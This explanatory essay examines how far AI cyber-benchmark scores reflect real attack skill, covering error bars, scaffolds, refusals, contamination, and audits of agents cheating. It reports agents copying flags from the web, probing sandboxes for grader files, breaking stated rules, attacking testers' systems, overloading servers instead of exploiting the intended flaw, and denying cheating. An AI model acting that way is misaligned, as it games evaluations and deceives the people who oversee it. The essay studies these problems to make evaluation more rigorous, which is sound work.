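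Some of the times are rough reconstructions. For the HackTheBox tasks, Zhang and colleagues could see only when each team had solved each puzzle, so they used the fastest time among the eight teams that had solved everything. A team that didn't finish the set may have solved a puzzle earlier. For MOTP, the researchers assumed that the puzzle was released with the second batch, 4 hours into the competition, because it was labelled "easy". The organisers announced the first solves at 4 hours and 52 minutes, which gives a time of 52 minutes. If the puzzle was available from the start, the time should be almost five hours.

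Even an exact time would be an imperfect measure of a puzzle's difficulty. A team may have several people, work on other puzzles first, or sleep. The fastest team also tends to be quicker in a larger competition, and HackTheBox had 4,493 teams while HKCert, where MOTP comes from, had somewhat over 500. A 50-minute puzzle from one competition therefore isn't necessarily easier than a 60-minute puzzle from another.

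### How precise is a score?

Suppose a model solves 32 of 40 tasks, or 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones and asks how far the score is likely to be from the model's average over the whole pool. The usual measure of this distance is the standard error. For tasks marked 1 or 0 it is

SE = √[s(1 − s) / n]

where s is the score and n the number of tasks. For 80% on 40 tasks, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) = 0.063, or about 6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 68% to 92%. For 50% on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the standard error is only 1.3 points and the interval runs from 47.5% to 52.5%.

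The formula fails when the success rate is 0% or 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right.

The formula also assumes that the tasks were drawn at random. Wang and colleagues did this for a 300-task version of CyberGym, which they drew from the full set of 1,507 to save money, so the formula is a sound guide to what a model would have scored on the full set. Cybench's makers instead picked 40 tasks by hand to cover a wide range of difficulty, and there is no obvious pool that these tasks represent. I would read the 6 points as a rough idea of how much the score might change if the same people built a second Cybench in the same way.

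For CyberGym as a whole, a standard error of 1.3 points is probably too small. More than a third of its vulnerabilities come from ten of the 188 projects, and an agent that can handle one flaw in a program can often handle others in it. The 1,507 tasks therefore provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks would. Miller shows how to correct for this, and on one reading test with several questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one.

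A forecast of the Cybench score itself concerns only the 40 fixed tasks, so the remaining uncertainty comes from random variation between runs. If the tasks' success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as in one of Miller's examples, this variation would give a standard error of 6.5 points for one run per task and 3.7 points for the average of three. Scores on real benchmarks probably vary less, since models solve some tasks every time and others never. More runs can reduce this error as far as the budget allows, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

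Chance affects a score most when there are few runs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 3 of 10. The second figure is 50% higher than the first, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Comparing two models on the same tasks is easier than judging either alone, because subtracting their results task by task largely cancels out the tasks' shared difficulty. By Miller's formula, if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the scores were independent.

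These statistical methods are not new, but as of July 2026 most published scores still came without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for computing them. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, want security benchmarks to report the spread between runs and the worst result as well as the average.

### What a different set-up does to the score

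**Scaffold.** The scaffold change that raised a result on MHBench from 3 networks to 37 is an extreme case, but smaller changes also affect scores. When Zhang and colleagues replaced single commands with a continuous terminal session, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20% and GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. GPT-4o often left out the character that acts as the Enter key, so its commands did not run. In another test, they asked for commands only, without notes. GPT-4o then submitted an incomplete flag in all three attempts at a task where the flag was in two pieces, and the one-answer rule ended each run.

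Two scaffolds can also get similar scores while solving different tasks. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym with four scaffolds and found similar success rates, but together the four solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone.

Many models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they reason before they act. On the 300-task version of CyberGym, GPT-5 scored 7.7% at the lowest setting and 22.0% at the highest, with the same scaffold and 100-step limit.

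The agents in the first Cybench tests had a budget of at most about 120,000 tokens per task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 50 million, roughly 400 times as many. It used results from ten models on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks, with five runs per task. The scaffold told the agent whether its flag was correct, so a wrong answer didn't end the run, and it summarised older parts of the transcript when the model's context window filled up. All ten models' scores were still rising when they reached the token limit.

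*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the score. The average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At $10 a run, running each of 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,500 per model, which is affordable for a government institute but a lot for a graduate student.

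AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled human longer, so a small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a large budget, so testing every model with a small one can make progress look slower than it is. AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for some comparisons over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

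Testers can do fewer runs when each run has a large budget. For several models on The Last Ones, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but 5 runs up to 100 million. The high-budget part of the curve, which matters most for a well-funded attacker, is therefore the least certain. Extra time also doesn't help every model. ExploitGym's six-hour runs raised Claude Mythos's score, but Yan notes that Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after the first half hour.

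**Safeguards and refusals.** A refusal counts as a failure, even if the model could have solved the task. Zhang and colleagues met refusals while testing their instructions, so they added a line telling the model that it was a cybersecurity expert taking part in a challenge. After that, only two of the eight models refused anything. ExploitGym's testers used OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that relax restrictions for vetted security researchers, but still met some refusals.

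Stopping to ask for confirmation can also lower a model's score. OpenAI's o4-mini passed only 37 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which ended the run because there was no user to reply.

Testers can handle refusals in several ways, and the choice changes the score. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 40 tasks and solves 15 of the other 30. If refusals count as failures, it scores 37.5%, which fairly measures what an ordinary customer would get. If the testers leave out the refused tasks, it scores 50%, but on an easier or harder set of tasks than other models faced. Of these methods, only switching off the safeguards, as AISI did for Zero Energy, directly measures what the model could do for someone who had removed them.

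### Who ran the test?

OpenAI's ExploitGym score for GPT-5.5 was twice the one the benchmark's makers measured. Companies have a commercial reason to publish high scores, but they also know best how to get good work out of their models and can often spend more on each attempt, so a higher score isn't necessarily exaggerated.

Independent testers can also get higher scores than a benchmark's makers. The US and UK government institutes ran Cybench when they examined the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best model in their test averaged 26.5%, compared with 17.5% for the best model in the makers' tests. It also solved a task with a first solve time of 75 minutes, while the makers' agents solved none above 11 minutes. The institutes allowed 100 steps instead of 15, used a different scaffold, and tested a newer version of Sonnet. The two averages are not enough to determine how much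 each of these differences contributed.

The name of a model may not identify it precisely either, as with the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

Testers may also use different tasks. GPT-5 scored 22.0% on the random subset of 300 CyberGym tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9%, the best result without extended reasoning, on the full benchmark. Random selection adds a standard error of only about 2 points. The models' different reasoning settings are a bigger problem. Yan gives 19.3% for Sonnet 4 with reasoning on, which would put GPT-5 ahead by about 8 tasks out of 300, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

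Leaving out tasks for a reason is riskier. Suppose a company's model solves 32 of Cybench's 40 tasks, and the company then drops four of the failures because their servers wouldn't start properly. The score rises from 80% to 89%. Dropping broken tasks may be justified, but the new score isn't comparable with one based on all 40. A forecaster who had predicted 80% would now be 9 points too low without having misjudged the model.

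## Does a passed task show that the model has the skill?

The pass rate is the share of tasks that the grader marks as completed, regardless of how the agent got that mark. A pass is good evidence of skill only if an agent without the skill could not complete the task and the grader passes only agents that completed it. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call these conditions task validity and outcome validity. They examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

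### What benchmark makers check

Benchmark makers first need to know that each task can be solved, because failure at an impossible task isn't evidence that a model lacks the skill. For each of Cybench's 40 tasks, Zhang and colleagues wrote a script that carries out the exploit and retrieves the flag. Their software reruns these scripts automatically, and a separate probe confirms that each task's server is working. *CVE-Bench* (2025) also includes a working exploit for every vulnerability.

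AISI once misconfigured a cyber task and made it impossible to solve. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model under test kept looking for a way to pass, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. If the model had got in, the grader might have recorded a pass on a task that could not be completed legitimately.

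Benchmark makers should also check that an agent can't pass by doing nothing, which is possible on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passes any agent that leaves the booking database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that never replies therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than an agent running on GPT-4o. CTF tasks are less prone to this problem because an agent that does nothing has no flag to submit.

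In the same audit, Cybench met every requirement for its tasks and grader. It lost marks only because it lacked protection against contamination, a plan for adding new tasks, error bars, and a result for an agent that does nothing. Two of Cybench's makers helped write the audit, but the benchmark's code is public, so others can repeat the checks.

A solution script proves that there is a legitimate way to get the flag, but it can't rule out others. An agent that is good at finding weaknesses in software may also find them in the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues call cheating and competence in this field "expressions of the same underlying capability" and conclude that the test environment has to be more secure than the target inside it.

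### Faults in CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues, some of whom had built CVE-Bench, also used their checklist on that benchmark and found two faults in its grader. One involved an attack that reveals a database's contents by making it pause whenever a guess is right. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command without checking that the database had run it, so an agent could pass with an attack that didn't work. This inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

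The other fault involved tricking a web application into contacting a forbidden server. Agents passed this test suspiciously often in trial runs, and it turned out they could contact the server themselves. When the researchers blocked that route, success rates fell by 10%.

The fault can't have inflated the first published results by 32.5 points, because the best score among them was only about 13%. The figure is better read as the number of points the fault could add to the score of an agent that happened to trigger it.

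CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, found another kind of false pass in its own version of CVE-Bench. Several models took a server offline by overloading it instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 4.8% of the runs succeeded this way. A real attacker who only wants a website offline might use this method, so these passes do measure some ability. But overloading a server takes much less skill than exploiting a critical vulnerability, which the benchmark is meant to test.

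In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe how they revised the benchmark to close such shortcuts. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), version 2.1.0 no longer accepts an uploaded file as proof of a successful attack and instead requires the agent to run its own code on the server.

But companies may keep using an old version after the repair. *CyberEvolver* also lists a 90% score that OpenAI published in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0. Much of the rise from 13% a year earlier is probably real, but we can't tell from the score alone how many passes relied on the faults.

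### Has the model already seen the answer?

Even perfect grading can't show whether an agent worked out an answer or already knew it. Contamination is a model's exposure to a benchmark's tasks or solutions, either in its training data or during the test. CTF tasks are especially prone to it because players often publish step-by-step write-ups of their solutions.

Zhang and colleagues tried to limit contamination by choosing recent tasks. Nearly half of Cybench's tasks date from after December 2023, the training cutoff for every model in their first tests except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have training data from well after the competitions, so the tasks' dates no longer protect against contamination.

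*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) avoided the problem by entering agents in live competitions, before anyone had published solutions. The agents shared one team account. The researchers' software tracked each agent's progress separately and sent the organisers only the first correct flag for each task, so the agents had little effect on the human teams' rankings.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with two scaffolds, in five live competitions in 2025. They also ran the same agents on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, which reuses competition tasks from 2017 to 2023. Each agent had up to three attempts per task. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the reused tasks and 6.3% of the live ones.

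Contamination could explain this gap, but so could harder tasks in the live competitions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. They compared the weights that the website CTFtime gives to each competition and found the weights broadly similar. However, Zhang and colleagues describe the tasks in NYU CTF Bench as university-level, and chose SekaiCTF, one of the five live competitions, as a source of professional-level tasks.

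In another experiment, Lee and colleagues told two of the models not to use any prior knowledge of the task. The number of solved tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had been recalling solutions. This is weak evidence, because chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten if the two sets of runs were independent. A model also can't forget something on request, and the instruction may have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge.

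#### Web search

*CTFusion* shows that agents with web search can look up answers during the test. When the researchers added web search to one scaffold, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The run records contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from a public source, and in the other 8 it followed a write-up. In one case the agent found a public software package that contained the answers to the whole benchmark. Across three models and 180 tasks, the rise amounts to about 62 extra solves, fewer than the 71 cheating attempts, so cheating could account for all of it.

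Banning web search would remove this problem but make the test less realistic, because human players and real attackers often search the web to learn about a type of weakness or a tool. However, a search for the name of an old puzzle can return its answer, whereas no such page exists for a company's network that nobody has attacked before. Live competitions use new tasks each time, so agents can search normally, but scores are harder to compare from one year to the next.

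### An audit of 22 models

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest study of cheating on Cybench. The researchers, who work at the security company dreadnode, tested 22 models from seven companies on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Each agent had a command line, Python, and tools for searching the web and reading pages. It made one attempt per task, with a limit of 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

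The researchers ran every model on every task with three different prompts:

- **Baseline:** the prompt did not mention cheating.
- **Standard:** the prompt told the agent to solve the task legitimately, and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the testing system.
- **Severe:** the prompt listed forbidden actions, warned that the run was monitored, and said that cheating meant automatic failure even with the correct flag.

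This gave 1,518 run records. The researchers excluded 23 of them because Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without doing anything under the standard prompt.

They then audited every record in four stages. First, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the whole record for signs of cheating. Second, a simple program searched the record for suspicious patterns, such as a web search that named the competition. Third, where the two results differed, the model reviewed the passage again in context. Finally, a human reviewer settled the remaining differences and checked cases that the model had not classified with confidence.

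The researchers counted it as cheating if an agent looked for published solutions or flags on the web, or probed its own sandbox for the flag or the grader's files. Agents were allowed to look up general techniques. The clean solve rate is the share of tasks that an agent passed with no sign of cheating.

| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Clean solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
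| Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

At baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-0528, which also failed every task. More capable models were neither more nor less likely to cheat.

A few lines of instruction greatly reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The number of runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which the model probed the sandbox rose from 15 to 20. Under the severe prompt, eight models still passed at least one task by cheating, and in seven runs the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

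Kouremetis and colleagues also found that four of the seven companies publish results from cybersecurity tests of their models, and that none of the four reports having checked those results for cheating. Anthropic had described Cybench as saturated because Claude Opus 4.6 had a nearly perfect pass rate. In the audit, that model passed 20 of the 23 tasks at baseline, but only 15 of them cleanly.

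#### Why did earlier audits find so little?

Two earlier audits of Cybench found much less cheating than Kouremetis and colleagues did, though the two audits used different denominators. Hamin and Edelman found that 0.3% of all runs succeeded through cheating, compared with 15.4% (78 of 506) in Kouremetis and colleagues' baseline. Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs (16 of 464), compared with 37.1% in the baseline. There are several likely reasons for these large gaps.

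CAISI searched old records, mostly of models from 2024 and 2025, and found only four cheated passes on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the only model in both CAISI's audit and the new audit, had no cheated passes in either.

Kouremetis and colleagues gave every agent a web search tool. The agents that CAISI caught had reached the web through their command line or Python, which takes more initiative than using a search tool.

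The new audit counts searching for a write-up as cheating, even if the search returns nothing. Stein and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent had used a public solution or tampered with the tests. CAISI's figure also leaves out failed attempts to cheat, which CAISI found were much more common than successful ones.

**Instructions.** Some testers already tell agents not to cheat. Under the severe prompt, only 5.9% of passes involved cheating, which isn't far from 3.4%.

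Nobody has tested these explanations separately, but the last one seems important, because changing the prompt alone removed most of the cheating. In the dreadnode audit, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 56.5% of runs at baseline, 30.4% under the standard prompt and 8.7% under the severe one. AISI's results also fit this explanation. AISI gives its agents explicit rules, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the same model cheated in 14.1% of cases.

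A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular set-up. *CheatBench* (2026), which plants opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task, likewise warns that a low score on it shows only that an agent did not take those particular opportunities.

### Is the clean solve rate the true score?

It is wrong to treat the pass rate as the inflated score and the clean solve rate as the real one. Kouremetis and colleagues come close to this when they write that GPT-5.4's baseline score was inflated fivefold, because it passed 10 tasks but only 2 of them cleanly. Their own results with the other prompts show why this is a mistake.

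| Model | Baseline: passes (clean) | Standard: passes (clean) | Severe: passes (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (3) | 11 (10) | 10 (10) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15) | 17 (17) | 16 (16) |

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 of the 23 tasks cleanly at baseline and 20 when the prompt told it not to cheat. A change in skill can't explain the difference, and luck is unlikely to, since the researchers estimate that two runs of the same model typically differ by no more than about 4 tasks. At baseline, the model evidently looked up answers to many puzzles it could have solved itself. It would rank eighth among the 22 models by baseline clean solves, but it ranks first under the standard prompt.

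A run that involved cheating is best treated as missing data, because it doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded honestly. This gives a range for the honest score:

clean solves ≤ honest solves ≤ clean solves + runs with cheating

At baseline, Opus 4.8 cheated in 15 runs and solved the task in the other 8, so its honest score could have been anywhere from 8 to 23. It scored 20 under the standard prompt, which is within that range. For all the models together, the range is 26% to 59% at baseline and 34% to 43% under the severe prompt. The clean solve rate is always the bottom of the range, and it is close to the honest score only when there is little cheating.

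Some cheated passes hide a real inability to solve the task. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages on honest attempts at a web task, ran out of ideas, and then found the missing trick in a write-up. Results for individual tasks help to separate such cases from those where the model could have solved the task without cheating. At baseline, 40 of the 78 cheated passes came from five tasks that no model solved cleanly. When the prompts discouraged cheating, models solved two of these tasks cleanly a total of 14 times. Models solved the other three cleanly only once in 195 runs across all three prompts, so they very probably could not have achieved the 20 baseline passes on those tasks without cheating.

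The clean solve rate can also be too high, because the model may have remembered some of the "clean" solutions from training. An auditor can see a web search in the record of a run, but not this kind of recall. The Cybench tasks in this study date from 2022 to 2024, so their solutions may have been in the training data.

The wording of the prompt may also affect the number of clean solves. Opus 4.8 had 20 under the standard prompt and 14 under the severe one, a larger drop than the researchers' estimate of chance variation. The threat of automatic failure may have made it avoid legitimate actions that looked risky, but this is only a guess with one run per task.

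For these reasons, testers can best estimate skill by giving the agent little opportunity or inclination to cheat, rather than by subtracting cheated passes afterwards. They can isolate the sandbox, use unpublished tasks and state the rules. A forecaster who predicted 20 for Opus 4.8 would look badly wrong against a ground truth of 8.

Cheating can also be evidence of a different skill. An agent that copies a flag from a website has shown only that it can use a search engine, but one that breaks into the testing system has carried out a real attack. OpenAI's agents carried out such an attack in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. It would be a mistake to record such a run as a failure and conclude that the model was harmless.

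### Tracing where the flag came from

An agent can also get a flag without the intended skill even when it follows the rules. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues introduced CTF-ABACUS, a system that reconstructs how an agent obtained each flag. They applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 tasks from four benchmarks, including Cybench.

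CTF-ABACUS puts an agent's actions in order and labels each one with a stage of an attack, such as gathering information or exploiting a weakness. It then looks for the first genuine exploit and the first appearance of the flag. If the exploit came first and the flag came from the target, the flag counts as backed by a demonstrated exploit. If the flag appeared only in the model's reasoning, human experts decide where it came from.

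The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Depending on the benchmark, demonstrated exploits backed 62% to 87% of them, with Cybench at the bottom. Taking all the benchmarks together, the flags divide as follows:

- **Demonstrated exploit:** 72.9%.
- **Derived by reasoning:** 10.9%. The agent worked out the flag without carrying out an attack that the record could show, and human experts confirmed the derivation.
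- **Unsupported:** 16.2%. In most of these cases, 151 in all, the flag was simply exposed where the agent could read it. Only 17 involved memory or an outside source.

The 62% to 87% range is too strict a measure of skill because it excludes flags that an agent worked out by reasoning, and an agent that solves a cipher this way has still solved it. Including these flags raises the overall share from 73% to 84%.

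Exposed flags were much more common in this study than looked-up answers. In the dreadnode audit, web searches accounted for nearly all the baseline cheating, probably because dreadnode provided search tools. An exposed flag is mainly a fault in the task or in how testers packaged it. On one Cybench task, Robust CBC, all six models read an exposed flag. The same task had no clean solves in the dreadnode audit, so its pass rate is poor evidence of skill in either study.

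Set-up faults can also lead to cheating. In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the website it was supposed to attack, so it found the organisers' public write-up and took the flag from there. Checking that the server was reachable would have exposed the problem before it produced a false pass.

#### Do the rankings change?

Counting only flags with a demonstrated exploit lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed how the models ranked. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall, 0.88 on Cybench, and −0.06 on a set of HackTheBox tasks, where the two rankings were essentially unrelated.

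The changes in order probably occurred mostly between models that scored close together, since all six lost a similar share of their scores. Agents typically recovered 87% of the HackTheBox flags, which leaves little room for their scores to differ, so a few tasks can reorder the models. The size of the correction depended far more on the benchmark than on the model, so Milner and colleagues recommend treating it as a correction to a benchmark's scores rather than a penalty for particular models.

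### How reliable are the judges?

Both audits used language models to read the run records because there were far too many for people to read in full. Milner and colleagues found that a simpler method, searching for suspicious commands, was useless. Their keyword detector marked 28.2% of the flags with a demonstrated exploit and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on what the agent did before it.

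Kouremetis and colleagues found that their judge worked well on short records but missed cheating in records of more than 100 messages. Tasks in their study averaged about 111 messages, so they added the pattern search and the human review. They didn't measure the error rate of the complete process. If the judge and the pattern search both missed a case of cheating, a human reviewer would probably never have seen it, so the true amount of cheating could be higher than reported. The strict rule about fruitless searches has the opposite effect, because it labels some passes as cheated when the agent gained nothing from its search.

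Milner and colleagues used two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in case either favoured models from its own company. Security researchers then judged a sample of 92 cases without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with it on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the flags without a demonstrated exploit.

These percentages are encouraging, but they don't allow for agreement by chance. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no statistic that does. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

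κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the sample had the same mix of cases as the full study, it contained about 77 genuine solves and 15 flags without a demonstrated exploit. The experts would have agreed with the system on 85 of the 92 cases, or 92%. But because most cases are genuine solves, two judges labelling cases at random in the same proportions would agree about 70% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, would be roughly 0.74. For a closely related statistic, Caban suggests a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory research and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is released. By that standard, CTF-ABACUS is reliable enough to show that a benchmark has a problem, but not quite reliable enough to settle a high-stakes decision. The figure for flags without an exploit would also be based on only about 15 cases.

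Agreement between judges doesn't prove that their verdict is right. Caban notes that judges can agree perfectly about distorted evidence, and two language models may well miss the same things.

Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't work well. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI therefore has people review the run records before it publishes a capability score. It reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published results. This gives some reassurance about results such as those on The Last Ones, but it depends on reviewers noticing what an increasingly skilled agent has done.

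Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest hiding random strings, known as canaries, in places that an honest agent has no reason to visit. If a canary appears in an agent's output, the agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't have, and the testers know not to trust the score. This check doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but it only catches agents that reach a place where someone thought to put a canary.

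## Do benchmark scores show what models can do to real systems?

Even if a model did not cheat on any task it passed, its score still comes from targets prepared for a test. Real targets differ from these in several ways, some of which make the score overstate what the model can do to real systems, while others make it understate it.

| In most tests | Against a real target | As a guide to real attacks, the score tends to |
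|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists, and the agent often gets a description of it | An attacker may search for days and find nothing | Overstate |
| Some tasks have no solution by the intended route | An attacker can move on to an easier target | Understate |
| A clear goal tells the agent when it has finished | An attacker must decide what is worth pursuing | Overstate |
| Only the intended flaw counts | Any way in will do | Understate |
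| Nobody responds to an intrusion, and alarms cost nothing | Defenders may notice the attacker and shut them out | Overstate |
| The flaws are old and public | The most useful flaws may be unknown | Overstate |
| There are no stolen passwords or careless employees | Many break-ins start with one or the other | Understate |

Agents' scores depend heavily on the help they get in tests. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the code of CyberGym's programs without describing the flaws, it triggered 3.5% of them, compared with about 9% with descriptions. Being told where to look also helps. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten small, cheap models on 95 real vulnerabilities. They didn't describe the flaws, but they told each model which files to examine, typically about 900 lines of code. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four passes. In a project the size of OpenSSL,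 choosing those 900 lines is a large part of the work.

Impossible tasks make a benchmark score understate a model's ability. ExploitGym's makers estimate that only 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities allow the required exploit, even with the usual defences switched off, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If 65% of the tasks are possible, a model that scores 42% has solved about two thirds of them.

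Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, listed 20 vulnerabilities in a website built as a flag-finding exercise. The usual grading would count only whether a model found the flag, not how many of these vulnerabilities it found. The researchers ran nine combinations of model and scaffold on this site and two others, and none found every known vulnerability in a single run. A company that wants to fix every vulnerability would therefore learn little from a flag score. The flag is a more sensible measure for an attacker, who needs only one vulnerability.

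Benchmark makers mostly use old flaws because they need a verified answer. Many of the programs in *ExploitGym* (2026) come from CyberGym, where every flaw already has a fix. Models may have read about such flaws in training, but Wang and colleagues found little sign that this helped on CyberGym. Claude 3.7 Sonnet triggered 11.9% of the flaws disclosed before its training data ended and 12.5% of the later ones. GPT-4.1's rate dropped from 9.7% to 5.6%, which could be chance. The later groups had only 88 to 142 flaws, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

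### From Cybench to a live network

The most direct way to check a benchmark is to run the same agents on it and on a real target. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, did this on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Ten security professionals and several agents looked for vulnerabilities, with the university's permission. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and seriousness.

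| Model and scaffold | Cybench | Points on the network | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 |
| GPT-5 with CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with CyAgent | 35% | 23.6 | 4 |

CyAgent is the scaffold from the original Cybench tests. The researchers built ARTEMIS for long jobs. A supervisor assigns work to other agents, and a separate step checks their findings. GPT-5 did almost equally well with both scaffolds on Cybench, solving 18 of the 37 tasks with one and 17 with the other. On the network, it scored nearly three times as many points with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. Cybench couldn't measure this advantage because each task is a single puzzle, which gives an agent little reason to divide up work or keep track of many leads.

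With CyAgent, GPT-5 was well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but slightly behind it on the network. This reversal is much weaker evidence than the scaffold result, because each agent had only one run on the network and both made four valid findings. A single finding of greater severity could have put GPT-5 ahead.

Another version of ARTEMIS used Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work and a mixture of models as supervisor. It scored 95.2 points, outscoring nine of the ten professionals. Someone who knew only that Sonnet 4 scored 35% on Cybench would probably have expected a much lower score.

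The agents missed some flaws that the professionals found. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints of varying strength about four of these, and it found each one at least once. This suggests that it had trouble recognising the flaws rather than exploiting them. Benchmarks that describe the flaw don't test whether a model can recognise it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) likewise concludes that success at individual steps doesn't reliably predict success at a whole attack.

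Even this test was easier than a real attack, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The agents' results are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform against defenders who were trying to stop them.

Wang and colleagues' test of CyberGym supports the narrow claim that models better at triggering memory errors described to them are also better at finding new ones. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the latest versions of 431 open-source projects for new flaws. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both found. GPT-5 had also done better on the benchmark, so they call CyberGym a "reliable proxy" for real-world ability. This overstates the result, because two models would rank in the same order on both tests half the time by luck, and the search used the same scaffold, kind of program and crash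 detector as the benchmark.

### Unknown flaws that turned up in testing

Benchmarks built from real programs sometimes lead to the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues took the 759 inputs that CyberGym's grader had rejected for crashing repaired programs and ran them on the latest versions. They traced the remaining crashes to 9 unreported vulnerabilities, which had existed for at least 969 days on average. The rejected inputs also exposed 18 repairs that hadn't fully fixed the original problem. A later search brought the number of new vulnerabilities to 34.

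Irregular reports something similar from FrontierCyber. While working on the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol found several unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile devices.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives eight leading models poor marks, mainly because they reported many flaws that didn't exist. Yet the same researchers used such models to find more than 100 new vulnerabilities in popular open-source projects. Both results can be true because a tool that is often wrong can still find many real flaws if people check every report.

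### The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company first gave the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's review in June reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities and its ability to exploit them.

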